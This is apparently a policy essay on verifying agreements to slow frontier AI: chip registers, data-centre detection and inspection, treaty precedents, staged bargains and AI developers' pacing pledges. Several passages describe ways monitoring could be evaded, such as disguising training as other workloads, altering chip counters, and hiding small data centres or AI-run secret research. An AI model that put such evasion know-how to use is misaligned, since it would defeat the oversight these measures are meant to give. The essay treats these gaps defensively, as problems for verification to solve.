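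They also suggest a cruder test, in which an official would pick a serial number at random and give the owner a day or two to deliver that chip to the nearest American embassy. A smuggler who had sent it to another country would struggle to get it back in time. As of September 2026, the United States used neither method to enforce its export controls.

### Finding data centres

Registers work best for new chips. Governments would have to find chips that disappeared before an agreement began by looking for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that cooling equipment is the most useful clue, but that it becomes much less distinctive as data centres get smaller. The table adds how long a data centre of each size would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit above which MIRI's draft bans training, at the chip speed MIRI assumes.

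| H100-equivalents | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A large water-cooling plant on a fairly small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months |

Analysts can already find the biggest data centres with satellite images. Joshua Clymer's software for recognising data centres found every one in its test sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can help, because data centres draw nearly constant power, but cryptocurrency mines and cold stores also draw power this way.

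These results cover buildings that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out disguised sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end would be hard to hide. They also warn that their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

On these figures, a government could break MIRI's limit in just over a day at a site that satellites might miss. A higher limit would be much easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run that size would take the same 10,000 chips more than three years. But these proposals would permit models trained with a thousand times as much computation as MIRI's limit allows, so they would suit only people who think the danger begins well above that limit. As algorithms improve, dangerous work can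 also move into smaller buildings.

### Inspecting data centres

Once a site is known, inspectors can visit it and compare the chips' serial numbers with the records. Avellar and Grunewald consider such visits the most effective established method, but also expensive and intrusive. American officials already use them to enforce export controls, but no agreement gives the United States and China the right to inspect each other's AI data centres.

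Inspectors who visit a site can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the men filled a site with dummy servers with serial-number stickers to replace machines they had already shipped, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against dummy servers by switching machines on and verifying each chip's identity with a cryptographic key built into it.

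Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, since AI can now generate a convincing live feed. An inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

An inspector can't determine from a chip count whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Cloud companies' billing records show who rented which chips and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from power consumption, network traffic and similar signals. But researchers measured that accuracy on ordinary workloads, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises training as something else.

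Checks would be more reliable if each chip counted its own operations and its owner could not alter the count. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner might be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and another four years to get it into wide use. He concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the furthest from being ready. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose chips that would stop working when they reached a limit, but concede that hardware changes need more research.

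Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether they got the same result. This would expose false declarations but not undeclared jobs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers what it would take to confirm that chips were only running existing models, not secretly training new ones. Its author would want something as strict as proof that accounts for more than 95% of the computation, or a complete wipe of the chips' memory every few minutes, and knew of no prototype that met this standard.

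Until better tools exist, governments could have people read the companies' own logs, as AI Frontiers suggests, or switch chips off. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre has no power, but the owner also loses every lawful use of it.

### Checking research

Some important AI research needs hardly any chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce a ban on such research, but leaves open which research they should ban. It lists 28 methods. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five target the use of monitored chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

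How well these would work depends partly on how much computation researchers need. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models. Researchers had developed about half of those techniques with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want more chips. If it tried to use a monitored data centre, inspectors could check the training code for methods they hadn't seen before.

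Expertise is also scarce. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people do work that matters to frontier AI, which is few enough to monitor. He expects a criminal ban would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave, but he calls this estimate speculative.

He trusts intelligence agencies and whistleblowers most to find secret projects. The US financial regulator already pays people who report fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present. Governments could set up these arrangements without new technology, but no international agreement yet provides them for AI.

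Declared companies would face closer supervision. Auditors could work at their sites full time, as nuclear inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could read the companies' code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs. For arms control, someone would have to show that the reviewing system was competent, had been given all the code, and could not be fooled.

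The greatest threat to this scheme is that AI may take over the research. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people work there, the chance that at least one does so is 87%, but if AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people remain, it falls to 18%. Unlike scientists, AI systems can't claim asylum, and they are much easier to copy and hide. Scher notes that governments could at least monitor AI systems far more intrusively than people without violating anyone's privacy, but they would first have to find the systems. Once human experts were no longer necessary, a hidden data centre would be enough for a secret project.

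### Two treaties on banned weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that even the 1% assumption may be far too optimistic for a closed society. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, much of it through a nominally civilian agency called Biopreparat. The convention provided for consultations between governments and, later, voluntary exchanges of information, but not inspections. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site.

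The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned its real scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. On those figures, the chance that any one employee would reveal the full story in a given year was well below one in 100,000. Opportunities to travel were often scarcest for the employees who knew the most.

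Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would learn the commercial secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. AI companies would probably object to inspections for the same reason.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger rules. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles.

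The convention relies on challenge inspections to find weapons that a country hasn't declared. The accused country can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter, and it can take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into the site. That delay might be acceptable for a chemical plant, where residues are hard to remove. An AI developer could delete a model and its logs in a few minutes, so an AI agreement would need records that the developer could not erase.

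No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A case in Britain is evidence that the threat of one has not been enough to deter cheating. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, the British government accused Russia of having secretly made and stockpiled such agents. It asked the OPCW to confirm what the substance was, but did not request an inspection in Russia. A government that requests one and finds nothing looks foolish, and may face a similar request in return. A weaker state would have even more reason to hesitate before accusing a country it relied on for chips.

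An AI agreement could reduce that problem by choosing some inspection sites at random. Those inspections would be routine, and nobody would have to make an accusation to start one.

### Promises a leader can prove it has kept

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals mostly with objects, which inspectors can count and destroy. A leading state's promises about AI would vary much more in how easy they are to check.

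| Promise | What others could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver chips | The recipient can count them and switch them on | Whether the leader intends to send more |
| Give access to a model | The recipient can test it regularly | Whether the leader has kept a better one for itself |
| Keep training below a compute cap | Inspectors can check declared chips and large data centres | Small or disguised sites |
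| Not exploit a lead | Victims may detect and trace some attacks | Preparations, and attacks that nobody traces |
| Negotiate in good faith | Anyone can see whether talks are taking place | Whether the leader wants them to succeed |

Delivery is the easiest promise to check because the weaker side can do so without inspecting anything in the leader's territory. A compute cap is harder to check, but inspectors could at least confirm that a leader's largest known data centres were complying. A promise not to exploit a lead covers so many kinds of behaviour, from cyberattacks to hard bargaining over trade, that the parties might not even agree on what would break it.

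Weaker states could ask for vague promises to be turned into specific steps that are easier to check. A leading state might promise to present a draft limit by a certain date, attend talks twice a year, and publish its reasons for rejecting other countries' proposals. These steps would not prove that it was sincere, but they would make obvious neglect easier to establish. The leading state could still complete every step without restraining its AI development, just as the nuclear powers could file their disarmament reports without giving up a warhead.

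### What a state could check without spies

Brazil could do a fair amount of checking itself. It could buy commercial satellite images, look for new data centres above about 10 megawatts, and compare them with public estimates of chip ownership. It could inspect data centres on its own territory, including those of American companies. It could also test newly released models. A model much better than the agreed limits should allow would be a reason to ask questions, but not proof of a violation, because a model's abilities are hard to predict. Brazil could also offer asylum to a whistleblower from either leading state, if it was willing to accept the consequences.

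A weaker state could not find a small hidden site in Nevada or Xinjiang, or tell what the chips in a large one were computing. A few other countries know more about the chip supply. Taiwan could require its manufacturers to report how many advanced chips they make, the Netherlands could require ASML to report how many machines it ships, and South Korea could require similar reports on specialised memory. If these countries shared the figures, everyone could estimate how many new chips should exist and compare that with what the leading states declared.

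For the rest, Brazil would need an international inspectorate. Coe and Vaynman think a third party can ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because it can inspect everything and report only whether the country is complying. Both sides have to believe that it will report violations and won't leak anything else. The CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq did lasting damage to that belief.

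Under MIRI's draft, the inspectors would represent mainly the United States and China, so Brazil would have to rely on what each reported about the other. If the two had privately agreed to ignore a breach, Brazil might never find out. An agency that hired staff from many countries and had to send its findings to every member would protect Brazil better. The IAEA recruits its inspectors from dozens of countries, but a government can reject any individual inspector, and a leading state would probably insist on the same right.

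## What a weaker state can do when a stronger one breaks its word

A weaker state such as Brazil that catches a leading state breaking its promise can usually only complain, stop keeping its own side of the bargain, or leave. A strong state can punish a weak one by cutting off chips, imposing sanctions or bombing a building. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party suspend a treaty after a serious breach, so the weaker state could legally stop keeping its side. But suspension hurts the stronger state only if it still wants what the weaker one is withholding.

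### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, more than Britain, France and China combined, according to Brookings' *Honoring Neither the Letter Nor the Law*. It sent them to Russia in return for reactor fuel, money to dismantle the missiles and bombers, and promises about its security. Russia supplied the fuel while the warheads were leaving, and the United States paid for the dismantling.

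Those promises are in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), which Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed in Budapest. The three nuclear powers reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's existing borders, refrain from using force against it, and not use economic coercion to make it serve their interests. They also committed to ask the Security Council to help Ukraine if it faced actual or threatened aggression involving nuclear weapons. All four agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

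The Budapest Memorandum does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate it, recalls in CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* that American officials told the Ukrainians the United States would act if Russia broke its word, but would not send troops. They never discussed what it would do instead.

The duty to consult under the Budapest Memorandum may have helped once. In 2003 Russia and Ukraine quarrelled over Tuzla, a small island near Crimea. According to Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, a former Ukrainian diplomat says informal talks under the memorandum, with the Americans present, helped end the crisis. In March 2014, after Russian troops had occupied Crimea, Ukraine asked for a meeting again. The American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris. Their Russian counterpart, Sergei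 Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. Russia annexed Crimea that month and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

Russia denies having broken the memorandum, but neither of its defences is convincing. In 2014 its officials said they had signed it with a different Ukrainian government. Pifer replied in Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* that such agreements bind states, whoever governs them. In 2016 Lavrov claimed that the memorandum's only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and he made much the same argument in October 2025, as Tyshchenko reported in *Russian foreign minister cynically claims Russia is not violating Budapest Memorandum* (2025). But the memorandum's first two paragraphs also contain promises about borders and force.

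Russia's better argument is that the memorandum is not a treaty. *The Budapest Memorandum's History and Role in the Conflict* (Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, 2025) agrees. American officials kept the word "agree" out of the text and recorded that "guarantee", in the Russian and Ukrainian versions of an earlier joint statement, meant only "assurance". Soldatenko thinks the negotiators left the legal status unclear on purpose, because Ukraine's parliament insisted on a legal document and the other governments would not sign one. The historian Mariana Budjeryn considers the commitments binding, as she explains to Pankieiev in the interview *Commitments to Ukraine in Budapest Memorandum are legally binding*.

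Some case law supports Ukraine. Grant (2014), in *The Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994*, describes how the International Court of Justice once rejected a minister's later claim that he had meant to sign only a political statement. But the Lieber Institute article expresses doubt that a binding treaty would have stopped Russia either.

The memorandum helped Ukraine ask for aid. The United States gave it well over $100 billion in the three years to the end of 2024, which Pifer considers consistent with what American officials had said in the 1990s. Ukraine could not get its warheads back, but Pifer doubts that it could have kept them, because they had a short shelf life and most of the plants that maintained them were in Russia. Ukraine's foreign ministry now calls the memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness" and wants NATO membership, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Foreign Ministry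 sees NATO membership as only security guarantee for Ukraine*.

### The 2015 deal with Iran

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme for a period of years. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the other countries would lift their nuclear-related sanctions. Iran acted first, and the main sanctions were lifted in January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed that it had removed most of its centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium.

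The deal included an unusually strong remedy called snapback. Any participant could complain to the Security Council that another was seriously failing to perform. The old UN sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A single Western government could therefore bring the sanctions back. Iran had no similar remedy against the United States. The text merely recorded that Iran would treat new sanctions as grounds for dropping its own commitments.

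President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the nuclear limits. He argued that the limits expired too soon and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. American officials had always described the deal as a political commitment, so in their view leaving it broke no treaty. Iran answered that the Security Council had endorsed the deal in a resolution that the United States had to respect.

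Iran kept to the limits for a year while European governments tried to make up for the lost trade. Their special payment channel completed only one transaction. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% needed for a weapon. That got the Americans back into talks, but the talks failed. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later US president would leave the deal again, and Soldatenko quotes the diplomatic reply, "There is no such thing as a guarantee".

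In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany responded to Iran's breaches of the 2015 nuclear deal by triggering snapback, the deal's automatic restoration of UN sanctions. The sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China called the step invalid. The mechanism had worked, but it penalized the weaker party for breaches that began a year after the stronger party, the United States, had left the deal.

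### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When inspectors suspected in 1993 that it had made more plutonium than it admitted, it gave notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In 1994 it made a deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, to be carried out in stages. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under inspection. In return, a consortium led by the United States would build it two power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and ship it 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in the meantime. The essential nuclear parts for the reactors would arrive only after North Korea had satisfied inspectors about its past.

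Both sides have grievances about what happened next. The oil often came late, and workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. Two months later American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea denied having admitted this, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant, so the suspicion was at least partly right. The oil stopped in late 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT immediately, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier. Many governments rejected that argument, and the treaty's members have never formally ruled on whether North Korea left.

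North Korea got a bomb and decades of sanctions, and nobody has attacked it. It could react so quickly because the freeze had left its nuclear facilities and material in the country, including about 8,000 spent fuel rods under inspectors' seals, whereas Ukraine's warheads had been taken out of the country by train.

### The strikes on Iran's inspected sites

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties because it had not explained uranium traces at sites it had never declared. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined in (Reuters, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, in The Straits Times). Both hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. According to AP, Trump said the aim was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and Iran replied that the attacks were unlawful.

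No article of the NPT forbids an attack on an inspected plant, but the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence, which is hard to justify when the programme had not yet produced a weapon.

Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA by law within weeks. Its foreign ministry says that Iran has committed no breach and that the attacks caused the loss of access, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The dates support only the second claim, because the loss of access followed the bombing but the dispute over the uranium traces came before it.

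Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that the inspectors left by the end of June 2025 for their own safety. Since then they have seen only the power station at Bushehr. They can no longer account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Weiss (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, writes that the inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began.

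In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any penalty. For that reason, an analyst quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) called it "an exercise in futility". In November the agency proposed that Iran let inspectors back in "incremental steps", according to its report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran's deputy foreign minister answered that nobody would see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

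Iran could also leave the treaty. In March 2026 members of its parliament submitted a withdrawal bill, which would also need the Guardian Council's approval (The Indian Express, *Iranian politicians push for nuclear treaty exit*, 2026). A committee spokesman argued that the NPT had brought no benefit and had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers (Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). Another bill followed the September referral. In mid-November a senior member of parliament was still calling withdrawal a national demand (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026), and Iran was still in the treaty. Leaving would alarm Russia and China too and give Iran's enemies a new reason to strike, so the threat to leave is probably worth more to Iran than leaving.

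### What it costs to go first

Going first was a mistake in only some parts of these bargains. Ukraine got its fuel, which arrived in stages as the warheads left, but it had trouble with the promise that was meant to last beyond the exchange. By 2014 Ukraine had nothing left that Russia wanted in return for keeping that promise.

Iran and North Korea kept the means to resume their nuclear programs, and both got Washington's attention when they did. But using that leverage is dangerous. Iran waited a year, moved in small steps, and was bombed within a few years. North Korea was protected while it built a bomb by conventional artillery within range of Seoul, and few countries have anything like that.

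A paused AI programme looks more like North Korea's frozen reactor than the warheads Ukraine gave up, because its owner could restart it. Switching the chips back on could take less than a day, whereas North Korea needed about two months to restart its reactor. However, AI models become outdated during a pause, while plutonium from an old reactor stays as dangerous as ever. If the length of tasks that the newest models can manage keeps doubling every four months, a developer that pauses for two years restarts with models that can manage tasks only one sixty-fourth as long. If it then improves only as fast as everyone else, it never closes the gap. It could partly catch up by copying published models, so the loss would be greatest for a developer that had been near the front.

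Most non-possessing states have no programme to pause, and expelling inspectors would not alarm anyone. Governments worry about what Iran is doing out of sight because it has enough uranium for ten bombs, but Washington could probably tolerate Brazil shutting inspectors out of a few data centres with too few chips for frontier training. Brazil would also have already disclosed where its data centres were, which matters if other states reserve the right to strike them, as they could under the MIRI draft, or practise deterrence by sabotage.

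### Remedies that need less trust

Two governments can set up a staged exchange themselves, with inspectors certifying each step. A leading state would probably accept one, since the United States has done so with both Ukraine and North Korea. But the method suits things that can be delivered in instalments, such as fuel or chips, and a promise never to attack can't be divided that way.

For promises like that, the stronger side could leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if it breaks its word. Iran and the United States did something similar in 1981 to end the crisis over American diplomats held hostage in Tehran. Algeria mediated, and Iran released the hostages once the United States had moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England. American banks later transferred more Iranian assets, $1 billion of which went into a separate fund in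 the Netherlands to pay Americans who won claims against Iran before a tribunal. Iran had to top up the fund whenever it fell below $500 million.

The deposit must be large enough that the stronger side expects to lose at least as much by breaking its promise as by keeping it. Suppose, as in the invented example used earlier, that keeping the promise costs it 5. A deposit of 5 is enough if the third party is certain to rule against a breach, but the deposit must be 10 if the chance of such a ruling is only 50%. An AI deposit would also need a holder that depends on neither side, perhaps a development bank with many members. In 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iran's oil money move from South Korea to Qatar for humanitarian purchases. Weeks later, after Hamas had attacked Israel, Washington and Qatar reportedly agreed to keep Iran from spending it. A leading state might deposit money,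 but it would be far less willing to deposit the weights of its best model, which the holder could leak. Deposited chips would lose value every year.

Drafters could also reverse snapback, so that the weaker side's duties lapse on a set date unless an independent panel certifies that the stronger side has delivered. The weaker side would then not have to accuse anybody. This would be easy to set up, except that somebody has to choose the panel. A leading state might let the panel rule on a plain fact, such as whether 1,000 chips had arrived, but it would surely refuse to let the panel release the other parties from their duties on the grounds that the leading state's negotiators had lacked good faith.

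Weaker states can arrange collective withdrawal without the leader's consent. They would agree that a breach against one of them releases them all. None of the three countries had the backing of such an agreement. Suppose the leader gains 6 in total from twenty states' restraint, or 0.3 from each, and still loses 5 by keeping its promise. If it breaks the promise and only one state leaves, it avoids the loss of 5 and gives up 0.3. At least seventeen states would have to leave before breaking the promise left the leader worse off, so the leader would try to buy off four of them. That shouldn't be difficult, because each state benefits when the others hold firm but would rather keep its own supply of chips. The twenty would also have to agree that there had been a breach. When the IAEA's board voted on Iran, only Niger joined Russia and China in opposing the referral.

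The remaining option is hardware that either side can disable. Each chip would need a new digital permission every few weeks, signed by both parties, and would stop working if either refused to sign. Chip designers such as Nvidia would have to build this feature in, and someone would have to make it hard to remove or hijack. If only Brazil's chips had it, Brazil would be weaker still, so some of the leader's data centres would have to use it too.

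A leading state probably would not give a foreign government the power to switch off its whole AI industry. It might agree to this for one large cluster, set aside as a kind of hostage, but even that would meet resistance. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and the company replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

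### Inspections for chips, step by step

Suppose Brazil accepts inspections in four steps of six months each, and the United States delivers chips after each step. The chips cost about $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025. Brazil's costs are invented figures for the secrets it exposes, the staff time it uses, and the AI training it gives up, none of which it can recover. Brazil loses most if the United States fails to deliver after a step. Its loss is then what it has spent so far minus the price of the chips it already holds. The United States loses most if Brazil expels the inspectors just after a delivery and keeps all the chips.

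| Step | Brazil accepts | Cost to Brazil | United States then delivers | Brazil's largest loss | Largest American loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A register of its AI chips | $10m | 500 chips ($15m) | $10m | $15m |
| 2 | Visits to registered data centres | $12m | 500 chips ($15m) | $7m | $30m |
| 3 | Continuous access to computing records | $20m | 1,000 chips ($30m) | $12m | $60m |
| 4 | Short-notice visits to any site | $25m | 1,000 chips ($30m) | $7m | $90m |

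Brazil never risks more than $12 million, compared with the $67 million it would risk by accepting all the inspections before receiving anything. The United States is less well protected. Its possible loss grows with every delivery until it reaches $90 million, the same as if it had sent all the chips at the start, although it can lose less by stopping deliveries if Brazil cheats early.

The money would hardly trouble Washington, but how the chips were used might. At the speed MIRI assumes, the first 500 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which it would ban training, in a little over three weeks, and all 3,000 could do so in four days. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the 3,000 chips would need more than ten years to reach it. So a leading state could offer this bargain fairly safely under a high limit, but under a low one even the first delivery would be a serious risk.

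The United States could protect itself by renting Brazil the same number of chips in an American data centre and cutting off access on the day the inspectors had to leave. But Brazil would not own the chips. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, it would have received about $31 million worth of computing by the end of the fourth inspection, in return for the $67 million it had given up. If access stopped then, it would have lost $36 million, three times its worst loss in the table. Chips installed in Brazil that needed regular American permission to run would divide the risk in much the same way, because Washington could switch off machines that Brazil owned.

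The United States and Brazil should avoid a final instalment of chips. Once it had arrived, the United States would have nothing left to withhold, and Brazil would have little reason to keep admitting inspectors. Because chips age quickly, the United States could instead replace a quarter of them every year for as long as the inspections continued. Each side would then always have more to receive from the other.

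## What AI developers promise one another

Each AI developer mainly wants its rivals to slow down when it does. Developers have no chips or inspections to exchange in instalments, and a company that slows down alone cannot make the others do the same. Its customers can switch to a faster rival, and its researchers may follow. If the most capable model poses the greatest danger, slowing down alone also hardly makes the world safer, because another company will train that model a few months later, perhaps with less care.

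This argument can be overstated. A developer that slows down at least reduces the risk from its own models, and if it is the leader, companies that train on its models' outputs will slow a little too. The argument is strongest when several developers are closely matched, as the leading American ones are.

### When "we will if they will" works

With a conditional promise, no developer has to slow down first. Suppose there are two developers, Firm A and Firm B, again with invented numbers. Each values its market position at 5 when both move at the same speed. If one races while the other slows, the racer's position is worth 8 and the other's is worth 2. Each also gains safety worth 4, but only if both slow. The table gives Firm A's total first and Firm B's second.

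| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 9, 9 | 2, 8 |
| A races | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

Each firm would slow if it were sure the other would too, since 9 is more than 8, and would race if it expected the other to race, since 5 is more than 2. If *p* is the chance that the other slows, slowing is worth 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*), so a firm slows only when *p* is at least 75%. Two firms that each put the chance at 60% will both race and get 5, although both would prefer the 9 they would get if both slowed.

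An agreement that takes effect only once both firms have signed solves this, because neither can end up with 2. A pair of loose statements doesn't solve it, because if each firm announces that it will slow once the other has, both can keep their word and never slow down. Somebody has to set a date, define slowing, and decide whether the condition has been met.

A signed agreement is not enough if the firms care less about safety. If safety is worth only 2 to each, both get 7 when they slow together, but a firm that races while the other slows gets 8, so each would like to sign and then cheat. Outside checks help because a firm that learns quickly that its rival is racing can speed up again before it has lost much. If checks cut the racing firm's payoff from 8 to 6 and raised the other's from 2 to 4, a firm would do worse by cheating than by slowing with its rival.

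| Value of safety to each firm | Confidence needed without checks | Confidence needed with quick checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | No level is enough | 50% |

With more than two firms, the promise must also specify how many have to join before it takes effect. If it depends on every frontier developer, one refusal releases all the others, but if it depends on only two, both may fall behind a third.

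### From OpenAI's charter to Anthropic's "significant lead"

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

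This would end a race by having one developer withdraw. But OpenAI would judge whether the rival's values were good enough, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. In June 2026, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules.

Anthropic's promise did not at first depend on what its rivals did. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. A revision in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger level without equivalent ones.

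The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, went much further. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a "significant lead" over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors continued. Instead, the company promised regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

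Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had read an early draft. He told *Time* he was worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The new condition also binds a company only when it is far ahead and can slow down without losing much. The promise lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If every developer adopted the same wording, at most one would have to pause, and that company would decide for itself whether it was far enough ahead.

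In Anthropic's defence, its old pledge required it to accept the payoff of 2 in the first table. Anthropic probably wouldn't have done so, so its rivals had little reason to rely on the pledge.

### The July letter and the September essay

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development. They signed as individuals, so they could not commit their employers to slowing down.

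Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make their models safer.

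Amodei's plan has three steps. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to extend the coordination to authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to only the first step. Amodei considers that step essential to the other two because evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping a promise about pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together" on standards while legislators deliberate.

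Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that developers should pace the frontier, and promised to have evaluators with the same level of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now SpaceXAI), wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Huamani reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers will never buy a dangerous product.

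Altman's reply was close to a reciprocal commitment, since one company matched a rival's step within hours. But both companies had promised to let outsiders watch, which is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

Critics distrusted Anthropic's call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would preserve its lead, much as a freeze between countries would preserve America's. Karpf allowed that the company's concern might be genuine, but thought it a poor reason to let the industry police itself.

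### What the evaluators have been able to do

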